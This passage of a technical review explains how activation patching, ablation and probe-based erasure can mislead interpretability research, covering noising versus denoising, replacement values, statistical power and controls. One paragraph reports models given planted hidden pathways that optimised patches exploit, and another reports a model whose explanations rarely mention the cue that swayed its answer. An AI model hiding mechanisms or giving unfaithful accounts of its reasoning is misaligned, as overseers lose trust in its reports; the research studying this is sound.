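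Heimersheim and Nanda also describe an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present there. Noising identifies both word vectors, the head and the neuron. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head brings back "Nobel" but leaves "Peace" corrupted, while restoring the neuron brings back the result of all the earlier steps.

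Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use this asymmetry to sort the connections in a circuit. A connection that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, and one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate. If both find it, it belongs to an "adder", where each input contributes its own share. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) sorts connections the same way. The two searches must be equally strict, because a looser search will pick up some adder connections that the other misses, and the method will then misclassify them.

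Chen and colleagues point out that most automated methods for finding circuits use only noising. Those that estimate each connection's effect from gradients miss both inputs of an OR gate. Those that remove connections one at a time usually keep one input, because the second becomes necessary once the first is gone. The resulting circuit reproduces the model's behaviour but omits the other input, which is also part of the mechanism.

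### The interaction inside a patching score

The two directions can also differ in circuits that are not clean logic gates. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive the exact difference. In Pearl's notation, let x be the clean prompt, x* the corrupted prompt and Z the component's value:

denoising effect D = Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))

noising effect N = Y(x, Z(x)) − Y(x, Z(x*))

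Both formulas compare the component's clean value with its corrupted value, but the rest of the model is processing a different prompt in each. The difference between them is the interaction:

I = N − D = Y(x, Z(x)) − Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*, Z(x)) + Y(x*, Z(x*))

So N = D + I, where I measures how much more the component matters when the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt. For either input of the OR circuit, D = 1, I = −1 and N = 0. For either input of the AND circuit, D = 0, I = 1 and N = 1. The total effect of the prompt is D plus the natural direct effect plus I. This sum accounts for the patient who needs both the drug and aspirin, for whom the direct and indirect effects are 0 and the interaction is 1.

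(The names are confusing. D is Pearl's natural indirect effect, but Vaidvanathan and colleagues use that name for N and call D the pure indirect effect. There is precedent for this. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines the natural indirect effect as N and mentions D as an alternative, while *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) traces the older name "total indirect effect" for N.)

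Interactions arise because a component's output joins a residual stream that also carries information around the component, and later layers process the sum nonlinearly. Let δ_A be the difference between the component's outputs on the two prompts, and δ_R the difference in the rest of the stream at that point. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that

I = δ_Aᵀ H̄ δ_R

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. It measures how far the later computation departs from a straight line. The interaction vanishes if the component has the same output on both prompts, or if the rest of the stream does. It also vanishes if the effects of the two changes simply add up, as they do when the later computation is linear.

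Similar prompts therefore tend to produce small interactions. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by N and by D and measured the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when the order is identical. It was 0.989 on a task where the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On the Mary-and-John task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it contained three unrelated names. They think the similarity of the prompts also explains why Vig and colleagues found that direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total effect.

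Noising several components at once brings in interactions among them. For two components,

joint effect of A and B = N(A) + N(B) + cross-interaction of A and B

With more components, the joint effect includes an interaction term for every subset of two or more, in addition to each component's own effect. For example, Vaidvanathan and colleagues gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which it should complete with a number above 41, and measured how far it favours valid endings over invalid ones. Ablating MLP 1 reduced this margin by 0.374 logits and ablating MLP 2 reduced it by 0.517, but ablating both reduced it by 1.107. This is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate reductions, and the difference is the MLPs' cross-interaction, which neither MLP's own score includes.

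### The Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small

Vaidvanathan and colleagues then measured all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 Mary-and-John prompts, using unrelated names in the corrupted versions. Wang and colleagues had already identified a circuit of 26 heads and worked out what they do. Early heads detect that "John" occurs twice. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use this to steer the name movers away from "John", so that they copy "Mary". Backup heads can do the copying when the name movers are missing, and negative name movers make the right answer less likely. The table gives the average effects of some of these heads on the logit difference.

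| Head | Role | D | I | N | Rank by D | Rank by N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.10 | Backup | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Early (repeated name) | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 4.11 | Early (previous token) | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
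| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Head 9.9 has the largest denoising effect in the model, but the interaction cancels almost nine tenths of it, since other heads can also write the name. Head 9.6 ranks second by denoising but 142nd by noising. Its noising effect is negative, so corrupting it makes the model favour "Mary" more. Keeping only the 26 heads with the highest noising effects would therefore discard a head that writes the right answer. Seven of the eight backup heads are in the top 26 by denoising, but three of those seven are outside the top 26 by noising, one of them in 128th place.

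The early heads show the opposite pattern. Denoising one of them inserts a signal about the repeated name into a run whose prompt doesn't contain "Mary", so the name movers have no "Mary" to copy. The model needs both the signal and the name, as in an AND circuit, and denoising supplies only the signal.

The denoising effect varied so much across prompts that its standard deviation was larger than its average for 22 of the 26 heads. The heads' individual scores also don't predict their combined effect. The circuit heads' denoising effects sum to 5.78 logits, but Vaidvanathan and colleagues put the circuit's joint contribution at only 1.52, with cross-interactions accounting for most of the gap.

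### Ranking components one at a time

A common way to find a circuit is to noise each component separately and keep the ones with the largest effects. If either of two components is enough to produce the behavior, both score zero and are left out of the circuit. Mueller points out that this problem affects any method of intervention where there are many possible simultaneous causes. Several methods improve on this ranking, but none fully solves the problem.

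One alternative is to rank heads by denoising. In GPT-2 small this recovers the name movers and most of the backups, but it loses nearly all the early heads, keeping only head 5.5 in the top 26. The S-inhibition head that ranked first by noising falls to 133rd. Someone relying on this ranking might well conclude that the model makes little use of the fact that "John" occurs twice.

Using more similar prompts shrinks the interaction, but it also removes some differences a patch can detect. If the corrupted prompt only swaps "Mary" and "John", it still contains a repeated name, so a head that detects repetition behaves much the same on both prompts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues say that such prompts would have left the early heads out of the circuit. They also warn against relying on benchmarks built from transformers compiled from short programs. Interactions vanish in those models, so a ranking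 method can do well on them and still fail on a trained model.

Researchers can also patch groups of heads, but they must first know which heads belong together, and a group can interact with the rest of the model as a single head can. Testing pairs is not enough to find the groups. Backup head 11.2 has a cross-interaction of only 0.008 with head 9.9, but 0.596 with the three name movers together.

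Vaidvanathan and colleagues recommend using the interaction as a diagnostic instead of trying to remove it. A large value indicates that a component's score depends on what the rest of the model is doing. This is useful, and requires only one more patched run than noising alone, plus an ordinary run on the corrupted prompt. But a small value does not rule out such dependence. Head 11.2's interaction is 0.002, but the head matters much more when the name movers are noised. Head 10.10 has a strongly negative interaction, yet noising the name movers has no clear effect on how much it matters.

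All of these single-component scores fail on a simple circuit. Let y = (A or B) and G, where every value is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Noising A leaves y at 1, because B is enough. Denoising A leaves y at 0, because G is still corrupted. A therefore has N = 0, D = 0 and I = 0, and so does B. The analysis by Chen and colleagues does not cover this case, since it assumes that each gate feeds the output directly. In the Mary-and-John circuit, two early heads that did the same job would be like A and B, because they have no effect without the name movers.

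Noising A and B together changes y from 1 to 0, but a researcher has to think to test that pair. Vaidvanathan and colleagues concede that only a full search over combinations is guaranteed to account for interactions, and that such a search is infeasible in current models.

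## What the component is replaced with

If the replacement value in an ablation preserves the information the component carries, the output can stay the same even though the model relies on that information (a false null). A replacement can also do damage of its own by giving later layers a value they never received in training or one that points to a wrong answer. An unneeded component then looks important (a false effect).

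The choice of replacement greatly affects how much damage an ablation does. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, ablated each head and MLP of GPT-2 small separately on the Mary-and-John task, using several kinds of replacement. For the median component, replacing the value with zero did about nine times as much damage as replacing it with the least harmful constant they could find.

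### Five replacement values

Write c(x) for the component's value on text x.

| Ablation | Replacement for c(x) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Can the model do the task if the component writes nothing? |
| Mean | the average of c(x′) over a set of texts x′ | Does the task need the component's value to vary with the text? |
| Resample | c(x′), for one text x′ drawn at random | Does it matter which text the value came from? |
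| Gaussian noise | c(x) + ε, where ε is random with mean 0 and spread σ | How much disturbance of this value can the model tolerate? |
| Optimal | the constant c* that does the least damage on average | How well could the model do with no information from the component? |

**Zero ablation** sets a component's value to zero. This removes both the component's average over many texts and its deviation from that average on the current text, whereas mean ablation removes only the deviation, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) notes in a study of attention heads in reasoning models. The average can be large. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes a 12-layer language model in which four attention channels, each a single number within a head's output, had magnitudes between 115 and 143 at every position and varied by only 0.002. Such channels convey almost nothing about the text, but zeroing them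 would take a large constant away from every later layer. Any resulting damage would mislead a researcher who wants to know what the channels convey.

Zero ablation can also produce a false null, because an activation of zero may itself carry information. Suppose a neuron is active only when a name occurs twice. On prompts without a repeated name, its activation is already zero, so zeroing it changes nothing, even though later layers may depend on its being off.

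Zero and mean ablation tend to give similar results when a unit's average activation is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used both methods to ablate the units most responsive to various grammatical rules, and compared the drops in accuracy. The drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five models with average activations of about 0.0001 or less. In GPT-2, where the averages are often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541. This disagreement matters because much of the evidence about ablation comes from GPT-2.

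The choice between zeros and averages can matter little in newer models. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the score fell by 40.6 with zeros and 36.3 with averages. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) repeated their zero-ablation experiments on five models, using averages instead of zeros, and reached the same conclusions.

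Mean ablation gives a false null if the average still contains what the researcher meant to remove. Li and Janson took a separate average at each token position, but only the longest prompts reach the last positions. The average at the very end would have been the value on a single prompt, so they pooled the late positions.

Mean ablation can also give a false effect, since the average may be a value that the component never takes. A neuron that is at −1 on half of all texts and +1 on the other half has an average of 0, which later layers never normally receive from it. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, checked how much of the damage from mean ablation comes from lost content in MambaVision, a family of image classifiers. They compared each ablation with a shuffled disturbance of the same size that was unrelated to what the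 block computed. In the smallest model, the shuffled version did almost exactly as much damage, though the damage was small, about a third of a percentage point per block. In DeiT-Small, another image classifier, the real ablation did up to 4.2 points more damage than the shuffled one, so the comparison can detect lost content.

**Resampling** gives a component a value that it really does take, but on another text, so the value may conflict with the network's other activations. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with a network whose natural states for some class fill a disc of radius r, centred at the origin. Combining the first coordinate of the state (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r). Each coordinate is natural, but the combined state is r√2 from the centre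 and so outside the disc.

Resampling gives a false null when the sampled text matches the original on the feature the component encodes. If a component encodes only whether the subject is singular or plural, and singular and plural subjects are equally common, half the draws leave the signal unchanged.

Adding Gaussian noise to a component's value leaves the original value in the sum, so weak noise can easily have no effect even when the model uses the component. A null result at one noise level is weak evidence about higher levels. Strong noise can make an idle component appear to matter, because it produces values unlike any from training.

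Some researchers instead replace the original value with a draw from a Gaussian distribution that has the component's usual mean and spread. *Conditional Co-Ablation* compared this method with zeros, averages and resampling by measuring how well the effect of ablating single heads identifies the backup heads of GPT-2 small. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the scores were 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampling, 0.699 with Gaussian draws and 0.753 with averages. None of these scores is good, and their differences show that the ranking of heads depends on the replacement.

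### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson split the damage from an ablation into two parts. *Deletion* is the loss of information about the text. *Spoofing* is the harm from false information in the replacement, which can make the model treat the text as a different one or put it in a state that fits no text.

They illustrate the difference with a model that has only two possible inputs, x and x′, and tells them apart using a single component. On each input, it gives the right answer a probability of 1. If an edit removes the component's information, the best the model can do is give each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead runs the model on x but inserts the component's value from x′, the model gives the right answer a probability of 0, and the loss is infinite. Both edits remove the same information, so the difference between the two losses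 is entirely due to spoofing.

Optimal ablation is meant to keep spoofing to a minimum. It uses the constant

c* = the c that minimises the average over x of L( f(x | do(component := c)), f(x) )

where L measures how far the altered output is from the ordinary one. Li and Janson used KL divergence. No formula gives c*, so they started from the average value and improved it by gradient descent, leaving the model's weights alone.

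No replacement chosen without regard to the text can do less damage than c*, the constant with the lowest expected loss. Any such replacement is either a constant or a random choice among constants, and the expected loss of a random choice is an average of the constants' losses, which cannot be lower than the lowest of them. Like c*, zero, mean and resample ablation remove all the information the component carries about the text, so any extra damage they do must come from the value they put in. For the median component of GPT-2 small, this extra damage made up about two thirds of the effect of mean ablation and more than four fifths of that of resampling.

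The average would be the optimal constant if the later computation were linear and the loss were squared error. Neither condition holds in a language model, but the average still came closer to optimal than zero or resampling did.

If zeroing a component does no damage on average, replacing its output with the optimal constant, c*, does none either, so a null result is harder to obtain under zero ablation. The two methods disagree when zeroing a component does damage but holding it at c* does not. In that case the model needs a suitable value from the component, but that value may not need to carry any information about the text. An engineer could remove the component and keep the constant in its place.

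Li and Janson treat a negligible loss under optimal ablation as evidence that a component provides no information relevant to the task. That conclusion is too strong if another component holds the same information, because optimal ablation addresses bad replacement values but not redundancy.

Using an optimal constant does make some experiments better at distinguishing important layers from unimportant ones. Li and Janson repeated the noise-and-restore test used for prompts like the one about the Eiffel Tower on GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. They restored five neighbouring attention layers at a time at the last token. With noise, no group recovered more than 20.2% of the lost probability, but with an optimal constant, layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%. Noise had also made unimportant layers look slightly useful. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery was 7.0%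 with noise and 1.7% with the constant.

A component that always gives strong, exact information may have no neutral value, in which case even c* gives the model false information. The search for c* could also find a value that triggers a mechanism the model does not normally use for the task, which would make the loss too low and produce a false null. Li and Janson think this is unlikely on complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste capacity.

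Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, gave four language models hidden pathways that stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt, then trained a method to find the best direction to patch. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81–100% of the method's successes came mainly through the planted pathways when those pathways drove individual neurons outside their normal range. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful patches relied on such out-of-range activity. Optimised values therefore call for some caution because they can exploit a hidden pathway if one exists, but Liu and Chen found little sign in the unmodified models of any that their test could detect.

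### Contrast and level

Patching and ablation measure different things even when neither goes wrong. Khemais derives the difference for a simplified network in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*. Each component, or *carrier*, writes a fixed direction multiplied by a number α(x) that depends on the input. The network adds up these contributions and converts the sum to a score, whose sign is the decision:

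score(x) = rest(x) + β₁α₁(x) + β₂α₂(x) + …

Here β is how strongly the score responds to a carrier's direction. If a researcher replaces α₁(x) with a number a, only one term changes, and the score moves by

β₁ · (a − α₁(x))

Now take two inputs, A and B. (These letters stand for inputs here, not components.) Patching the carrier's value on A into a run on B means setting a = α₁(A), and deleting the carrier means setting a = 0. The score on B therefore moves by

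patching: β₁ · (α₁(A) − α₁(B))

ablation: −β₁ · α₁(B)

Patching measures how much the carrier differs between the inputs, while ablation measures its level on one of them. Either measurement can be large when the other is zero.

Suppose two carriers each contribute +3 on input A and −1 on input B, and the decision is the sign of their sum.

| Run | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3 + 3 = +6 | −1 − 1 = −2 |
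| Patch one carrier from the other input | −1 + 3 = +2 | 3 − 1 = +2 |
| Delete one carrier | 0 + 3 = +3 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

Patching either carrier's A value into B turns −2 into +2 and reverses the decision. Deleting either carrier leaves both decisions as they were. A researcher who only ablated would find two dispensable carriers, and one who only patched from A into B would find two that each control the answer. In fact the two carriers together account for the whole difference between +6 and −2. (Patching in the other direction, from B into A, does not reverse the decision.)

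Deleting a carrier doesn't change the decision on B, but it does move the score from −2 to −1, so the null result depends partly on what is measured. It also depends on the value that replaces the carrier's output. The average over equal numbers of A and B inputs is +1, and substituting it for one carrier on B gives a score of 1 − 1 = 0, which is on the decision boundary. With three B inputs for every A input, the average is 0, and mean ablation is identical to deletion. With mostly A inputs, the average exceeds +1 and the decision on B flips. The same carrier can therefore pass or fail a mean-ablation test depending on which inputs are averaged.

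A carrier that contributes +5 on both inputs gives the opposite pattern. Patching does nothing because the contribution is the same on both inputs, but deleting the carrier lowers both scores by 5. The capital-city neurons that Yavuz studied behaved much like this. Zeroing them did damage, but swapping in their values from other capital questions did almost no damage.

Khemais's formulas assume that editing one carrier does not change the others. In a transformer, the MLP after an attention head takes the head's output as input, so editing the head can also change the MLP's output. Khemais measured this change in 39 ablations of small trained transformers and found that the larger it was, the worse the simple sum tended to predict the edited network's behaviour. In one of these networks, as in the example, patching a site pushed the score past that of the input the patch came from, while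 ablating the same site left most of the answers correct.

### Deleting what a probe found

Researchers often want to remove one piece of information and leave the rest of an activation intact. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that they train to predict some property of the text from the model's activations. When there are two classes, the probe's weights define a single direction w, scaled to length 1, and removing it from an activation h gives

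h′ = h − (h · w) w

If the model still does its task, it may not have needed the property, or the property may still be there. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) tested whether the property was gone by training a new probe on the altered activations. The networks were small transformers and several kinds of recurrent network, with four layers of width 128. Each had learned to track one of three things: whether the number of 1s so far in a string was odd or even (parity), the combined result of a sequence of permutations, or how deeply brackets were nested.

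The property was still there after Jiang deleted one direction. The new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 trained networks.

Suppose a network stores a yes-or-no property y twice, as h = (y, y), and a probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y). The old probe then fails, but a newly trained one reads the second copy perfectly. The model's accuracy collapses if later layers use the first copy and doesn't change if they use the second. Either way, h still contains y, so neither result shows whether the model needs it.

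Deleting one direction reduced the networks' performance on the parity and permutation tasks by 0 to 4.9%, but the refitted probes show that this is not evidence for or against the networks using what the original probe found. In one larger, pretrained model, the deletion removed almost nothing, because the direction that predicted parity varied no more across inputs than a random direction did. Deleting it reduced performance by 0.02%.

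### Iterative nullspace projection

The remedy is to keep deleting. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced the method, called iterative nullspace projection, to strip protected attributes from a model's representations:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Project the probe's direction or directions out of the activations.
3. Train a new probe on what remains and project out its directions too.
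4. Repeat until no linear probe does better than chance.

The deleted directions together span a subspace. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) paired this kind of erasure with a test of the model's behaviour, and Jiang did the same by deleting the subspace inside the running network.

This may take dozens of directions, and deleting that many can damage a network regardless of what they encode. Jiang therefore also deleted random subspaces with the same number of directions. The table gives some of the results as the share of above-chance accuracy the network lost.

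| Task and network | Directions deleted | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 96 on average | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Parity, Mamba-2 (a recurrent design) | 66 on average | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| Permutations, transformer | 96 on average | 0.968 | 0.039 |
| Brackets, transformer | 32 | 0.829 | 0.038 |
| Brackets, transformer | 100 | 0.932 | 0.586 |

The results reversed the conclusion, showing that the networks had needed the deleted directions. In nine of the ten combinations of network type and task for parity and permutations, the networks lost 78–98% of their above-chance accuracy on average, while random deletions removed at most 3.9%. The bracket results show why the control matters, because 100 deletions remove most of a 128-wide layer, and deleting random directions then does more than half as much damage as deleting the chosen ones. The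 comparison is much clearer at 32 deletions.

Without the random control, iterative projection can produce false effects. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) used it to remove information about grammatical relations from BERT, an older language model. BERT's accuracy at predicting words fell from 94.1% to 8.7%, which on its own would suggest that the model depends heavily on grammar. But deleting 779 random directions, as many as the projection had removed, reduced accuracy to 4.7%.

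They then tried mean projection, which deletes one direction per grammatical class, found by comparing the average activation for that class with the average for the rest. This took only 41 deletions. Accuracy fell to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% after deleting 41 random directions. Giving the model back the correct grammatical labels raised accuracy to 96.8%, so the lost grammatical information probably did cause most of the drop. LEACE, a related method proven to remove all linearly readable information about the property, gave similar results.

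Erasure is harder in larger networks. Jiang deleted up to 256 of the 768 directions in two pretrained models fine-tuned on the parity task, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. The models lost 71% and 89% of their above-chance accuracy, compared with 2.4% and 1.3% when random directions were deleted. But across the pretrained experiments, new probes fell to chance within the deletion limit in only 4 of 16 cases. When erasure is incomplete, a loss of accuracy is still informative, but the absence of a loss would not be, because some of the information is still available to the model.

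Even complete linear erasure can leave a property that an MLP could still compute. Suppose a network stores two numbers, each +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and the property is whether they match. Every weighted sum of the two numbers is uncorrelated with whether they match, so a probe fitted by logistic regression, as Jiang's were, gets weights of zero and can only guess. An MLP could get the answer by multiplying the numbers. The erasure procedure would nevertheless classify the property as absent and stop before deleting anything. A drop in accuracy is easier to interpret than no drop, but it shows only that the model could not do the task without the erased directions, and the computation may take place elsewhere.

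In one of Jiang's parity networks, a four-layer Mamba, the procedure finished after 23 deletions. New probes then had 51.4% accuracy, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the network still solved the task as well as before. It may not have needed parity at that layer, or it may have kept parity in a form that linear probes cannot detect.

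## Whether the experiment could have shown an effect

A null result is evidence that a component is idle only if the experiment would have shown an effect had the component mattered. An experiment can miss a real effect because the code ablated something else, because the score was already at its floor or ceiling, or because there were too few prompts to tell a small effect from chance.

### What the code zeroes

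In GPT-2 small, each of an attention layer's twelve heads produces 64 numbers per position, which the code joins into one list of 768. The layer multiplies this list by an output matrix to get the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream. The first 64 numbers in the joined list come from the first head, but every number in the layer's output mixes contributions from all twelve. Zeroing the first 64 output numbers therefore removes a little of every head's contribution without removing any head entirely.

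The two lists have the same length and are easy to confuse. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake while auditing an existing program and tested its effect on the results. The model had to continue a sequence of four random words followed by the first three again, such as "apple river stone chair. apple river stone". Huang ablated all 144 heads one at a time, once with the faulty code and once with a corrected version. The effects measured by the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and the two versions shared none of their five most important heads. On DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001.

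Faulty ablation does change the logits, so checking only that the intervention does something will not catch the error. Huang checks that the code zeroes all of the requested head's numbers and no others, and that it restores the original output when switched off. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) used a complementary check, replacing an activation with its own value, which should have exactly zero effect.

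### Floors and ceilings

GPT-2 small got none of Huang's 200 addition problems right, so no ablation could have lowered its score, even one that destroyed whatever arithmetic the model can do.

The model scored 99.5% on the copying task. Ablating one of the five most important heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which would reduce a typical probability of 44% to about 29%. This drop doesn't affect accuracy if the right word still ranks first, so log-probability is the more sensitive measure. Log-probability also has room to fall on the addition problems, where it averaged −7.44.

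*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes another symptom of a ceiling. Patching effects were positive and negative in no sensible pattern because the outcome was already at its maximum.

Log-probability is also an imperfect measure, because it changes when a model becomes more or less confident without ranking the answers differently. In MambaVision, the family of image classifiers that Kousar and Zia studied, some interventions lowered accuracy while raising the average probability of the right class. They therefore also recorded the right class's rank among the 1,000 possible classes, which stays the same when all the logits grow or shrink in proportion. An effect that appears only in log-probability may be just a change in confidence.

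### Text that never changes

Generated text has the same limitation as accuracy. Under greedy decoding, a model always writes its most probable token, so the text changes only if an intervention makes a different token the most probable.

Eftekharizadeh ran into this in an experiment on whether models' explanations draw on the real causes of their answers. Each multiple-choice question began with a sentence saying that a domain expert had concluded the answer was a certain option, which was always wrong. This sentence made Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option, but the model hardly ever mentioned the expert when asked to explain its choice. Eftekharizadeh found a direction in the residual stream that encodes which option the expert named. One edit erased the activation's component along this direction, and another set it to the value it would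 have had if the expert had named a different wrong option. Eftekharizadeh repeated both edits along two control directions, for a total of six edits on each of 194 questions.

Of the resulting 1,164 measurements on the written explanations, 1,126 were exactly zero. These zeros don't show that the edits do nothing, because the measure cannot register anything smaller than a changed word. The bootstrap, the usual way of estimating uncertainty, doesn't account for this limit. It resamples the observed results, so if they are all zero, it gives an interval from 0 to 0. Eftekharizadeh treats the zeros as a limit of resolution and does not use them to claim equivalence.

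Results from Llama-3.2-3B, another model in the study, support this caution. There, 1,987 of 2,010 measurements on the text were exactly zero. Yet erasing the direction shifted the probabilities for the explanation's first word by 0.28% of the shift that came from naming a different option in the prompt, with an interval of 0.22% to 0.35%. (Most of this small effect also appeared with a direction fitted to scrambled labels, so it is not good evidence that the explanation uses the expert's opinion. It does show that the probabilities can move while the text stands still.)

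A deliberately enormous edit changed the text. This showed that the code was reaching the model, but not that an edit of ordinary size could have changed a word. Eftekharizadeh did not then increase the strength until the text changed, because that would have meant searching for a setting that gives a positive result.

The same loss of information occurs when researchers ask a model a yes-or-no question. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal activations of eight models and asked them whether anything had changed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same answer every time, so its answers carried no information. But its confidence in that answer tended to be lower when its activations had been altered. Given one altered and one unaltered trial chosen at random, its confidence correctly identifies the altered one 64.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

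### How small an effect the data can rule out

Even when a measure can change, an experiment needs enough data to show an effect. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, point out that a non-significant difference can mean that no meaningful difference exists, or that one exists but the data are too few or too variable to reveal it. Equivalence testing distinguishes these cases, unlike the ordinary significance test. Lakens (2017) introduces the method to psychologists in *Equivalence Tests*.

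The researcher first names the smallest effect that would matter, say 2 percentage points of accuracy in either direction. She then tests two hypotheses, that the true effect is at or below −2 and that it is at or above +2. If she can reject both at the 5% level, any effect is probably too small to matter. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and +2. The interval is 90% because each test allows 5% on its own side.

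Suppose a researcher runs a model on the same prompts with and without a certain head. Of *n* prompts, *b* are right only with the head in place and *c* only with it ablated. The change in accuracy and its standard error are

d = (c − b) / n

SE = √( (b + c)/n − d² ) / √n

The table uses invented numbers. In every case, the ablation changes 6% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse and lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, and only the number of prompts differs.

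| | 400 prompts | 4,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Right only with the head (b) | 13 | 130 |
| Right only without it (c) | 11 | 110 |
| Change in accuracy | −0.5 points | −0.5 points |
| Standard error | 1.22 points | 0.39 points |
| 90% interval | −2.5 to +1.5 | −1.1 to +0.1 |
| Smallest effect detectable with 80% power | 3.4 points | 1.1 points |
| Result for bounds of ±2 points | Inconclusive | Equivalent |

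Neither difference is statistically significant, but the smaller experiment is compatible with a loss of 2.5 points, which is more than the researcher was prepared to ignore. If a paper reported only the lack of significance, readers would draw the same conclusion from both experiments.

The researcher could have foreseen this by calculating the study's power, which is the chance of a significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. A study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the usual significance threshold plus 0.84 for the 80%). With 400 prompts, the power to detect a true loss of 2 points was only about 37%. About 1,200 prompts would have raised it to 80%.

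*Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a study of how language models' stored memories differ between models, found a non-significant difference of 0.009 on its scale. With 172 cases, the study could have reliably detected only differences of about 0.033 or more. Detecting a difference of 0.009 would take 10 to 15 times as many cases, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. The paper therefore treats a small real effect as at least as plausible as no effect.

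Running both versions of the model on the same prompts makes the estimated effect much more precise. If the researcher in the example had used two separate sets of 400 prompts, and the model was right about 80% of the time, the standard error would have been 2.8 percentage points instead of 1.2. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the paired calculation where practical.

The bounds are the most debatable part of the procedure. No universal rule exists for choosing them, and Tomek and colleagues ask researchers to state and justify their choice. A loss of half a point per head may be acceptable to an engineer who plans to delete one head, but it should matter a great deal to one who plans to delete a hundred, even before considering how the losses combine.

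Ferrara reports the tightest bounds that the data support, which avoids having to choose them. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered trials, the models' yes-or-no reports came within 0.15 percentage points of chance. The bound covers only those reports, so it is consistent with one model's confidence carrying information.

### Positive controls

A positive control is an intervention already known to have an effect, tested with the same procedure as the intervention in question. If the procedure detects no effect from the control, a null result for the component is uninformative. For example, Ferrara trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to report alterations to its activations. The same scoring procedure then classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered trials correctly, so the ordinary models did not fail because the procedure was incapable of registering success.

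A positive control can also fail. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether ablating a feature (a direction learned from the model's activations) harms the prediction of its associated word more than other predictions. As positive controls, it used the directions that most directly change the word's logit. The test detected 90% of them in Pythia-160M. In Pythia-410M, ablating these directions often did not harm the associated word's prediction more than others, so the control could not validate the test there.

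Even a validated test detects only one kind of effect. Across both models, ablation supported the expected role of 45% of the features, while activating features where they were normally inactive supported it for 65%. Someone who used only ablation would have dismissed some features whose role the other intervention supports.

Reblitz-Richardson describes a control that failed more subtly. The experiment tested whether certain directions in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct lay within a subspace associated with moral content by measuring how much of each direction fell inside it. The control directions, which were known to represent moral content, scored 0.40 to 0.47 at one token position, below the threshold of 0.557 set by random directions. A low score at that position was therefore no evidence that any other direction lay outside the subspace.

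An experiment that passes a positive control also needs a power calculation, because the control's effect may be much larger than the one in question. A model trained to report alterations, for example, gives a very strong signal, and a procedure that detects it could miss a weak one. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026) reports this problem in a study of physiological responses. The positive controls passed for individual participants, but a later calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect in an individual.

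### Size-matched random interventions

Positive controls cannot show that an ablation does damage by removing what the component carried. Showing this requires a size-matched disturbance like the one Kousar and Zia made by shuffling the values of the ablation's disturbance across channels.

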